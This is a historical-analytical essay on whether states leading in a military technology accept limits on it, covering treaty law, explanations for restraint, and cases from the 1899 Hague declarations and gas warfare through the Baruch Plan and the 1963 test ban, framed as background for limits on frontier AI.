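# Whether the leading power in a technology accepts limits on it: weapons cases from 1899 and frontier AI

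## Technology leaders, restraint regimes and the ways a leader can respond

Will a state that leads in a military technology accept limits on it, and on what terms? The United States helped ban blinding lasers in 1995 but did not join the ban on cluster munitions that many of its allies negotiated in 2008.

Blinding lasers are beams built to blind people permanently. Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that release many smaller explosives over an area, some of which lie there unexploded. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. Governments now face the question of whether to accept limits on artificial intelligence (AI), where American companies lead and Chinese companies are the nearest rivals.

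### Leaders, followers and limits

A technology leader is the state, or in AI also the company, with the most advanced usable version of a technology when limits on it are under discussion. The follower is the closest rival. A restraint regime is any shared limit on developing, testing, holding, using or transferring a technology, whether governments write it into a treaty or match each other's political pledges.

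That last definition is wider than Vaynman's, which covers only written agreements between states, because unwritten limits can also hold. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that legal status has little bearing on whether a limit holds, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs without any formal agreement. The definition is also narrower in one respect. Vaynman counts terms that victors impose on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, but this definition excludes them because they bind only the loser. They are not shared limits, and we can learn little from them about how a leader treats limits on itself.

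Limits also differ in what they restrict. Some keep states from getting the underlying technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid making and stockpiling the weapon but don't restrict the technology, while New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped how many weapons each could have. Other rules cover only use in war. The type of limit matters to a leader because a limit on access mainly affects states that don't have the technology yet, whereas a ban on stockpiles most affects the state with the largest one.

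### Who is ahead?

Which state has the "most advanced usable version" of a technology is a matter of judgement. The leader may be a different state if the measure is the best prototype, the largest stock, the strongest industry, or a state's own belief that it is ahead.

Missile defence around 1970 shows how hard it can be to say which power leads in a technology. The Soviet Union had an anti-missile site at Moscow, while the US Congress had funded only the first phase of an American system. Judged by deployed systems, the Soviet Union had a fair claim to lead. But as Maurer recounts in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard expected American precision manufacturing, electronics and computing to produce something far superior to any Soviet system. So in 1971 their department sought terms that would allow four American bases for every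 Soviet one.

Counting stocks can also mislead. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States could keep ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's. But it also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia, where the two were most likely to fight.

Published estimates of the US lead over China in AI differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found in data running to late 2025 that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. But Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported by Business Today (2026), described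 the gap as "effectively closed". It found that models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that by March 2026 the best American model was ahead by only 2.7%.

Different units probably explain some of this, since a small difference in score can take months to make up. But they can't explain the disagreement over whether a Chinese model ever held the top place, because the answer depends on whose tests one trusts. CAISI's comparison over time also covers only models that companies have released, so it doesn't show how good the best prototype inside a laboratory is.

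In a negotiation, what each side believes about their relative capabilities may matter more than who is right. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models (Froman and McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the model's hacking abilities and found them significantly below those of the newest frontier models (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Officials who accept Moonshot's claim would see a mutual freeze as a deal between equals, while those who accept CAISI's estimate would see it as a promise by China to stay eight months behind.

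### More than yes or no

A leader facing a possible limit can respond in at least five ways. It can propose the limit itself. It can join after shaping the text to spare what it wants to keep. It can stay out but comply, refusing to sign while largely following the treaty's terms. It can refuse the limit and carry on as before. Or it can defect, accepting the limit and later breaking or leaving it. Defection differs from refusal because other states have by then given something up, expecting the leader to do the same.

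A leader's conduct doesn't always fit into one of these. A leader can shape a treaty that it has no intention of joining. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament think tank, American pressure on allies over joint military operations led to one of the most disputed articles of the cluster munitions ban. Leaders that stay out of a treaty but comply with it can also do so to varying degrees. The Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* credits Washington with earlier commitments to restraint on those weapons, but notes that Ukraine has used American-supplied ones.

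A simple count of who joined a treaty therefore misleads. On cluster munitions, the count shows that 111 countries have ratified and groups the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine together as countries that have not, although their conduct has differed. Joining also means different things for different leaders. A leader that joins after writing itself an exemption may give up nothing, while one that accepts the full text may have to destroy weapons it values. A leader can also leave, as the United States did after three decades as a party to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Counting treaty members also leaves out the tacit restraint over neutron bombs and every proposal that failed before anyone could sign it.

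A better question for each case is what the leader gave up that it would otherwise have built, kept or used. This is harder to answer because it requires evidence of what the leader wanted, which governments rarely publish at the time.

### How a state joins a treaty, and how it leaves

This section needs some legal terms because leaders have used nearly every step in the treaty process. Most of the rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It applies only to treaties that states concluded after it took effect in 1980, but the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes the convention's rules as a written record of long practice, so they are also a fair guide to older cases.

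A state usually signs a treaty before ratifying it, and for most arms treaties signature alone is not binding. A state that signs subject to ratification shows that it is willing to continue the process. It must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. The state consents to be bound by ratifying. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home, which in the United States requires two-thirds of the Senate. Ratification can take decades. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

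Even then the treaty may not be in force. Negotiators often require a fixed number of ratifications first, and they may require that particular states be among them. If the leader is one of those states, it can keep the whole treaty from taking effect by not ratifying.

A reservation is a statement by which a state joining a treaty excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for itself. States may make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if any one country broke it. These reservations turned a ban on using gas into something closer to a promise not to use it first.

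A state can leave a treaty that has an exit clause by following the clause. If there is no clause, it may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and it must give twelve months' notice. Exit clauses are therefore worth securing in negotiations. Officials in President Nixon's Defense Department and National Security Council staff insisted that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake, though the Soviet delegates thought the language unnecessary. Withdrawal under an exit clause is lawful for small states as well as leaders. Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions ban, the first by any member, became final in March 2025 (Human Rights Watch 2026). If a state instead commits a serious breach while still a party, the other side of a two-party treaty may end or suspend it, and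 the members of a larger treaty may do the same if all of them except the violator agree.

How negotiators adopt a text matters as much as how states join it. International conferences adopt texts by a two-thirds vote unless the participants choose another rule. Some bodies work by consensus, so any participating state can block the result. The main consensus forum for conventional arms is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols each cover one kind of weapon. In 2021, Russia and Cuba blocked even informal consultations on the incendiary weapons protocol, although Ireland's proposal to hold them had wide support (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Consensus can also frustrate a leader. In 2011, the members failed to agree on a cluster munitions protocol that the United States backed (Kimball, *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions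 Protocol*).

Blocked states can also leave the forum and write a treaty among themselves. That treaty can be stricter because it doesn't need the leader's consent, but the leading powers usually don't join it. The cluster munitions ban began this way. According to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, Norway started separate talks after the United States and Britain stopped the CCW from opening negotiations in 2006.

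Verification, finally, is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. It guards against breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit. Lamberth and Scharre describe several levels of verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections. Members of the landmine and cluster munitions bans have to be open about destroying their stocks but need not admit inspectors. For the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own intelligence.

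### Five explanations to test

Scholars and officials have offered several explanations for why a leader accepts a limit in one case and refuses it in another, and each predicts something different about the historical cases.

The simplest explanation for why a leading power accepts limits on a weapon is that the weapon has little military value. Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible it seems, and resist limits on anything that gives a decisive advantage. If so, leading powers will give up weapons their forces can do without and keep the ones they depend on, however cruel. States should also find it easier to ban a weapon before any army has used it widely in battle than to ban one already in their arsenals.

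A second possibility is that the leader accepts a limit to freeze its lead, because the limit stops followers from catching up. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president in a 1969 memo that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best." If this explanation is right, leaders will offer limits while they are still ahead, on terms that let them keep what they have. Followers will complain, and leaders will leave once the terms stop favouring them.

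A leader may also accept limits because it fears the technology will spread. It expects rivals to have the technology soon whatever it does, and thinks it would lose more than they would if everyone had it. It should then be willing to give up its own weapons too, most readily when the technology is cheap to copy. Both this bargain and freezing a lead become more attractive as rivals catch up, so we can distinguish them by whether the leader keeps its own stock, but not by timing alone.

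In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection makes arms control difficult. A deal needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but the same monitoring may show a rival where to strike or how weak the other side's forces are. Sometimes no level of openness is both enough to expose cheating and safe for the state being monitored. If this argument is right, we would expect limits where states can check compliance from outside, by satellite or espionage, or where inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side is complying. Elsewhere, we would expect talks to fail even when both sides would be better off with a limit.

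The last explanation is that moral or domestic pressure, from revulsion at a weapon, campaigns, allies or a reluctant legislature, makes it harder for the leader's own government to refuse limits. If so, acceptance should follow public campaigns and votes, change when governments change, and sometimes cover weapons that the armed forces want to keep. This explanation can also combine with the others. Laird and Packard wanted twelve missile-defence sites. They came to support a strict treaty, which would hold the Soviet Union to the level that Congress would allow the United States, only when Congress looked unlikely to pay for the sites.

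## Bullets, bombing and gas, 1899 to 1945

In 1899 delegates from 26 states met at The Hague for the first general conference on limiting arms. Russia called the conference as it was falling behind Germany and Austria-Hungary, which had recently acquired quick-firing artillery. Tsar Nicholas II's war minister wanted to avoid the cost of matching it. He first suggested a private deal with Austria-Hungary to postpone the new guns, but Russia could not easily leave out Austria's ally Germany, and the proposal grew into a general invitation. None of the great powers wanted broad limits, and the talks on army sizes, military budgets and new technology failed. The delegates did agree on three declarations, which restricted expanding bullets, gas shells and bombing from balloons. Each declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and stopped applying if an outside state joined the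 war.

### Expanding bullets

Britain led in expanding bullets because its army had adopted them and few others had. An ordinary military bullet of the 1890s had a hard metal jacket and could pass through a body without spreading. The dum-dum, named after the arsenal near Calcutta that first made it, left the tip of the lead core bare, so it flattened on impact and tore a wider wound. Veterans of the 1895 Chitral campaign, on India's north-west frontier, had complained that the army's new narrow bullet often failed to stop a charging man.

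Swiss and Dutch delegates raised the subject of expanding bullets at The Hague after an outcry over Britain's use of them in Sudan. Supporters of a ban relied partly on Paul von Bruns, a Tübingen professor who had fired such bullets into animal carcasses. Sir John Ardagh, the British military delegate, replied that von Bruns had used a different bullet from the British one. He also argued that a European soldier lies down when hit, whereas a "fanatical barbarian" keeps coming. Captain William Crozier of the United States complained that the conference was condemning the dum-dum bullet without proof. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban.

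Ardagh's colonial argument does not fully explain the British vote. The declaration applied only between its parties, so Britain could have joined and gone on using dum-dums in its colonies. It had accepted a ban on exploding bullets on those terms in 1868. Ardagh wrote that he would have accepted the ban on expanding bullets too if he had not doubted that the standard British bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". Officials may also have worried that a ban would discredit colonial use even where it did not legally apply. Still, Ardagh's admission suggests that Britain mainly wanted to keep the option of using expanding bullets in Europe.

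The ban required almost no change from the governments that voted for it, since few of their armies used the weapon. The surgeon Sir Alexander Ogston pointed out that all the fast modern rifle bullets caused terrible wounds, including those that other European armies carried.

Britain had not joined the ban on expanding bullets when it fought the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, but its army did not issue the expanding Mark IV bullet to the troops, and its commanders protested when the Boers fired expanding bullets at them. Britain joined on 30 August 1907, according to treaty papers published by its foreign ministry, the FCDO (1907), under a Liberal government that wanted a reputation for arms control. The army had already dropped its plans to use the bullets, so Britain gave up little, although its military delegates still advised joining only if every state did. The United States never joined.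 Its Defense Department holds that expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are designed to cause needless injury.

### Bombing from the air

The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons ran for only five years. Crozier thought balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit noncombatants without helping the attacker. He expected balloons to improve, so he proposed a time limit. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), from the American military academy at West Point, notes that two older accounts disagree about his role. In one, Crozier pressed hard for a permanent ban, while in the other, the American delegation led the opposition to a permanent ban. His reasoning fits the second account better.

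By the time the second Hague conference met in 1907, the ban had expired and steerable airships had arrived. France was the leading air power, according to the Lieber Institute. Germany had a significant airship fleet and Russia was expanding its own, while Britain and the United States had negligible military programmes.

The French delegate Louis Renault opposed renewing the ban. He argued that an army could lawfully shell an arsenal and so should be free to bomb one, and that flight was progressing too fast for France to give up its benefits. Germany would vote for renewal only if everyone did, which French opposition ruled out. Italy proposed wording that would have let military crews bomb from steerable airships. Britain, which had refused the ban in 1899, now favoured it. Its delegate Lord Reay asked whether it was not enough for nations to fight on land and sea. As an island that relied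 on its navy, Britain had a great deal to lose from aircraft that could fly over the fleet, and it had almost no air force to give up.

The conference adopted a British wording, which extended the ban to the end of a third peace conference, by 28 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions. But France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Japan did not sign. Britain and the United States ratified on the same day in November 1909, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. The ban therefore bound mostly states that could not yet do much bombing. A Belgian delegate had urged renewal to refute the claim that governments had accepted the 1899 ban only because balloons were useless, but the result mostly confirmed that claim.

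France did better with its own proposal. The conference agreed to add the words "by any means whatever" to the existing ban on attacking undefended towns. This put aircraft under the same rule as artillery, so they could still bomb defended places. It is an early example of shaping, and the leader gave up very little.

Italy carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in November 1911, during its war with Ottoman Turkey. When a member of Parliament asked that month whether the two sides were observing the 1907 ban, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, replied that Italy had not signed it (Hansard, 1911). Turkey had signed it but, according to the Dutch list, never ratified it.

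By the time of later attempts to limit bombing, governments already had bombers. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. Other states rejected the plan, some because any country with civil aircraft would keep much of its ability to bomb. The 1907 declaration was to last until the third peace conference, which never met, so it never expired. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". The Axis powers had never joined the declaration and it did not apply to a war that included them, so this was hardly defection.

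### From Mahan's objection to Ypres

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate in 1899, voted against the ban on gas shells. He said that no army had a working gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would be decisive or needlessly cruel. He added that people had once condemned firearms and torpedoes too, and he saw no logic in sparing soldiers gas while allowing a navy to sink a ship at midnight and drown four or five hundred men. Britain's Admiral Sir John Fisher had been willing to accept the ban if it was unanimous, but when Mahan held to his vote, Britain voted no as well. Britain accepted the bans on gas shells and expanding bullets on the same day in 1907. The United States never joined the gas-shell ban.

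Mahan objected in general to banning weapons before they had been used. He was not protecting a lead, because the United States had no gas weapons. Most other governments knew as little about gas weapons but concluded that they should be banned. The political scientist Richard Price argues that gas was easier to ban at The Hague because delegates presumed that armies did not need it.

Germany accepted the ban, and it had more to gain from gas than any other country. Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, traces its later lead to its chemical industry, its universities and the chemist Fritz Haber. These became a military advantage when the war settled into trenches in late 1914. The French had fired tear-gas rifle grenades since August, to little effect. According to *Gas Warfare*, in the war encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, German irritant shells also failed against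 the British in October 1914 and the Russians in January 1915. The Germans then looked for another way to deliver gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, they opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front, and the wind carried about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards the French lines.

The 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC text) covered only "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread harmful gas. Germany's defenders argued that it had not broken the declaration because it released its gas from cylinders in trenches, and they added that the French had used gas first. The words "sole object" left a second gap, because a shell that scattered both gas and steel fragments arguably had two objects.

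Opponents had a good answer in the 1899 rules on land warfare, which also banned poison and poisoned weapons however an army delivered them, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* points out. In *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law*, the legal historian Miloš Vec describes how the argument after Ypres drew on both the Hague texts and centuries of older thinking about poison.

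Germany's legal defence was also weak in practice. German forces had tried shells first and turned to cylinders because the shells didn't work, so the legal argument looks like a justification found afterwards. By 1916 Germany was firing shells full of lethal gas, which undermined most of what remained of the defence. Germany had defected from the limit, even if it never admitted this. Many senior German officers detested gas at first, but that did not stop its use.

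Germany's lead did not last long. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and the main armies then competed to introduce stronger gases, including phosgene and mustard gas. Jones estimates that chemical weapons caused half a million casualties over the whole war. The declaration ceased to bind anyone once a non-party joined the war. This happened, at the latest, when the United States entered in 1917, a further consequence of Mahan's vote that he can't have intended.

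### American proposals and the American Senate

The United States finished the war with a large gas plant at Edgewood, Maryland, and then became the main sponsor of a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, technical experts advised that governments could realistically forbid only gas attacks on cities, because any peacetime chemical industry could make the weapon. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes wanted to prohibit all use of gas in war, and an American advisory panel under General John Pershing, who had commanded US forces in France, agreed. The conference adopted his ban as Article 5 of a treaty that also restricted submarines.

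The Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote, but it never took effect because France, which had to ratify it, objected to the rules on submarines. The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90*, on a website about chemical disarmament, shows that a later regional agreement took its wording from the treaty's Article 5. But by 1925 no worldwide ban was in force, and nothing limited the trade in chemical weapons.

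In 1925 the American delegation to a Geneva conference on the arms trade proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. States without a chemical industry objected that they would lose access to gas while the producers kept theirs. They had a point, since the ban would have preserved the producers' lead. The delegates also struggled to separate weapons from ordinary industrial chemicals, as The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* explains, and had no existing treaty against the use of gas on which to base export controls. France therefore suggested banning use instead, and Poland had bacteriological weapons added. The delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925. Public opinion helped, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* links the Protocol to a widespread fear that aircraft would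 drop gas on cities.

The politics in Washington had changed since 1922. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, under Major General Amos Fries, organised opposition to the Protocol. The service had nearly lost its independence after the war, and a treaty against its weapon threatened its budget and purpose. The American Chemical Society and the chemical industry, which had an interest in military research and in the plants built up during the war, joined the campaign. So did veterans' groups, notably the American Legion, whose members feared the country would rely on a treaty and send soldiers unprotected against an enemy who broke it. Opponents also claimed gas was more humane than high explosive, because it killed a much smaller share of the men it injured.

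Pershing wrote in favour of ratification, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported it. But in December 1926 its chairman, William Borah, could not find a two-thirds majority, and the Senate sent the Protocol back to committee without a vote. The United States did not ratify until 1975.

The American government had wanted much the same thing in 1922. That year's clause moved through the Senate in under two months, as part of a popular naval settlement and before the gas lobby had organised, whereas the Protocol waited more than a year for its debate. Domestic pressure can therefore work against limits as well as for them, and groups that depend on a weapon have a strong reason to lobby against limits on it.

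### How reservations made a ban on first use

The Protocol prohibited using gas in war, but not making it, storing it or training with it, and it set up no inspections. It bound states only towards others that had joined. Britain, France and the Soviet Union narrowed it further with reservations that freed each of them from its promise towards an enemy that used gas, or whose allies did.

A government with such a reservation could lawfully keep a large stock of gas and use it in reply to a gas attack. It had reason to keep one, since its main protection against cheating was the ability to retaliate. These states had given up only the right to use gas first against another party. This was a small concession for a leader in chemical weapons, which could keep its arsenal and the industry behind it.

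The promise not to use gas failed when the victim could not retaliate. Italy and Ethiopia had both ratified it, but Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in the war of 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937.

### Nerve agents and the Second World War

In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered tabun while looking for new insecticides. It was the first nerve agent, a chemical that stops the body from switching off signals to its muscles, so that victims suffocate. Sarin followed two years later. By 1945 a German factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. The Allies had nothing similar and did not learn about the German nerve agents until they captured shells near the end of the war.

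German leaders did not know this. In May 1943 Hitler asked the IG Farben chemist Otto Ambros about the Allies' capabilities. By his own post-war account, Ambros replied that the basic chemistry had been in the open literature for decades, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, and that they could outproduce Germany in mustard gas. Ambros gave this account as a defendant or prisoner and had good reason to present himself as a restraining influence. But other evidence supports his main point. German specialists had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on related compounds, and they took this for military secrecy, although the secrecy was actually about insecticides.

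In the Second World War, neither side deliberately used gas on a large scale on the battlefields of Europe. But the German state murdered enormous numbers of people, most of them Jews, with gas in its extermination camps, so its restraint on the battlefield did not come from a general revulsion among its leaders against killing with gas.

In *Chemical Weapons and Deterrence* (1984), the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon treats fear of retaliation as central, and the record for Europe after 1941 supports him. In May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would answer a gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on German cities. In June 1943 Roosevelt promised retaliation in kind and ruled out American first use. In that respect the United States stayed out of the gas ban but complied with it. By then Germany was losing control of its own skies, and its army depended on horses, which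 were hard to protect from gas. Britain also feared retaliation. When Churchill asked his military planners in July 1944 to study using gas on Germany, they advised against it, partly because Germany could respond with gas attacks on British cities.

But fear of retaliation does not explain some episodes well. In the summer of 1940, British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed on British beaches, although this would have broken Britain's promise and invited German retaliation. Governments also had just as much reason to fear the bombing of their own cities, yet they bombed each other's. Churchill wrote in 1944 that in the previous war everyone had used gas and thought it forbidden to bomb open cities, and that now it was the other way round.

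Lack of preparation explains more of the early years. In 1939 no army had the stocks, training or delivery systems for a major gas campaign. Gas was also of little use in Germany's fast offensives of 1939 and 1940, because it contaminates the ground an attacker wants to cross. It might still have been useful in other situations, such as against the crowded beaches at Dunkirk. Lack of preparation also does not explain why armies that had used gas so heavily until 1918 had invested so little in it since.

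In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price accepts that deterrence and poor preparation mattered, but argues that the prohibition had already marked gas as a special kind of weapon. The Hague declaration set it apart before anyone had used it, and the Protocol did so again. Officers therefore saw little point in building doctrine around it, and decisions to use it, unlike decisions about artillery, went up to heads of government. On this view, the stigma helped produce the lack of readiness that other historians treat as a separate cause. Price also notes that the stigma applied among "civilized" states, which made it easier for Italy to ignore in Ethiopia.

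The Pacific war offers the best test of Price's view. By 1945 Japan could hardly attack American cities with gas, though it could still have used gas on the Chinese. American forces were losing thousands of men to defenders in caves and tunnels, where gas would have been effective. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the idea of using it in May 1945, but the United States did not, partly because of Roosevelt's pledge and a shortage of stocks in the theatre. Deterrence alone can't explain that restraint. The stigma probably contributed, but the war ended before an invasion of Japan could show how much.

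## The nuclear lead, orbit and multiple warheads, 1946 to 1974

When the Second World War ended, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a clearer lead than any state had held in gas or aircraft. Over the next three decades it proposed or accepted several limits on nuclear weapons while it was ahead, and historians disagree about why. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that Washington used negotiations to keep its advantages over the Soviet Union, first in the number of weapons and later in their quality. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, puts more weight on the two powers' shared interest in avoiding war and stopping nuclear weapons from spreading to other states. The two accounts partly agree, because Cameron also finds that American officials sought an edge while they negotiated.

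### The Baruch Plan

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. From late 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace President Truman's belief in a long monopoly to Groves, who controlled most of the secret information. If Bush and Conant were right, the United States had reason to trade away a monopoly it would soon lose anyway, but if Groves was right, a trade would give up two decades of advantage.

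The first detailed American plan came from a State Department committee in March 1946. Its technical advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not prevent bomb-making if governments ran their own nuclear plants. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread those plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

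Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the authority but left more of the industry in private hands, and he added punishment for violators. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out the steps in order. States would first agree on a charter for the authority. One of its earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would then manage the dangerous plants, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its remaining know-how only once this system was working and the penalties were in place.

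Baruch's most disputed demand was that no state be able to use the veto to shield violators. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed that the commission would answer to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers could block a decision. Baruch argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left no time for a long debate.

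The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order. States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy their existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The draft had no inspection system that could satisfy Washington. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned in October that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies the following month. By the end of the year Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

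On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its report, which contained Baruch's main terms, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss 1946, *New York Herald Tribune*). Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima.

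### A sincere offer or a way to keep the monopoly

There are good reasons to take the offer seriously. If every stage had been carried out, the United States would have had no bombs, and an international body would have run its most valuable plants. No leading power at The Hague had offered anything comparable. There was also an obvious reason for the order of the stages. American forces in Europe were shrinking fast while the Soviet army remained there, and OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, says that Washington would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm.

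Maurer reads the same order of stages as also preserving the American monopoly throughout the transition, whose length nobody had fixed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a hidden American veto, since the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium resources early on and the United States could then abandon the process having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its ore, and that the plan asked it to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

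The United States could have made a smaller concession by halting bomb production during the talks. Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, considered this in an October 1946 memo, which Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture"*. Tolman advised against a halt because the Soviet Union would say that production was continuing in secret, and because resuming production later would damage relations. These are fair points, but the United States had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947, and Wellerstein notes that none of them were assembled, so a halt might not have weakened it much in the short run.

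The scientists and officials who wrote the March plan seem to have meant it, but Baruch and his advisers were prepared to see the talks fail because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades without an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The offer began as a response to fear that nuclear weapons would spread, and the men who took charge of it turned it into something closer to a way of freezing the American lead.

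A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Inspection was also a problem for both sides. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and American bombers could have used that information. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off.

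Losing the nuclear monopoly did not make American officials keener on control. Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950. That year NSC 68, a major policy review, advised against seeking a deal because it would mean "relatively greater disarmament of the United States than of the Soviet Union", according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

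### The test ban of 1963

The next serious proposal was a complete ban on nuclear tests, and talks on it began in 1958. In Maurer's account, President Eisenhower's administration had a competitive reason to want a ban, because the Soviet Union was behind in the test data needed to make warheads small enough for missiles. A ban then would have kept it behind.

The talks stalled over underground explosions. Instruments outside a country could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. The two governments then set underground tests aside and, with Britain, signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but permits underground tests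 as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory. Open-air tests give off fallout that other countries can detect from their own territory or from aircraft, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests, so weapons designers could still do a great deal, including most of the work on smaller and more efficient warheads. The United States had tested underground regularly since 1957, while the Soviet Union had done so only twice. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could therefore increase American nuclear superiority. He told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, something similar in private, saying that both countries should "continue to expand their forces". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked for a vigorous underground programme as a condition of their support.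 They got it, and over the following decades the United States conducted many more underground tests than the Soviet Union.

McNamara was trying to win over senators and a nervous ally, so his words are better evidence of what they wanted to hear than of why Kennedy wanted a treaty. The treaty also froze one area in which the Soviet Union was ahead. In October 1961 it had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, far larger than anything the United States had tested, and neither side could test such a weapon underground. McNamara accepted that the Soviet Union led in very large bombs but thought this had little military importance. Maurer himself observes that the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty only after it had caught up in atmospheric testing. This limits his thesis, because the follower accepted a freeze only once it had little to lose.

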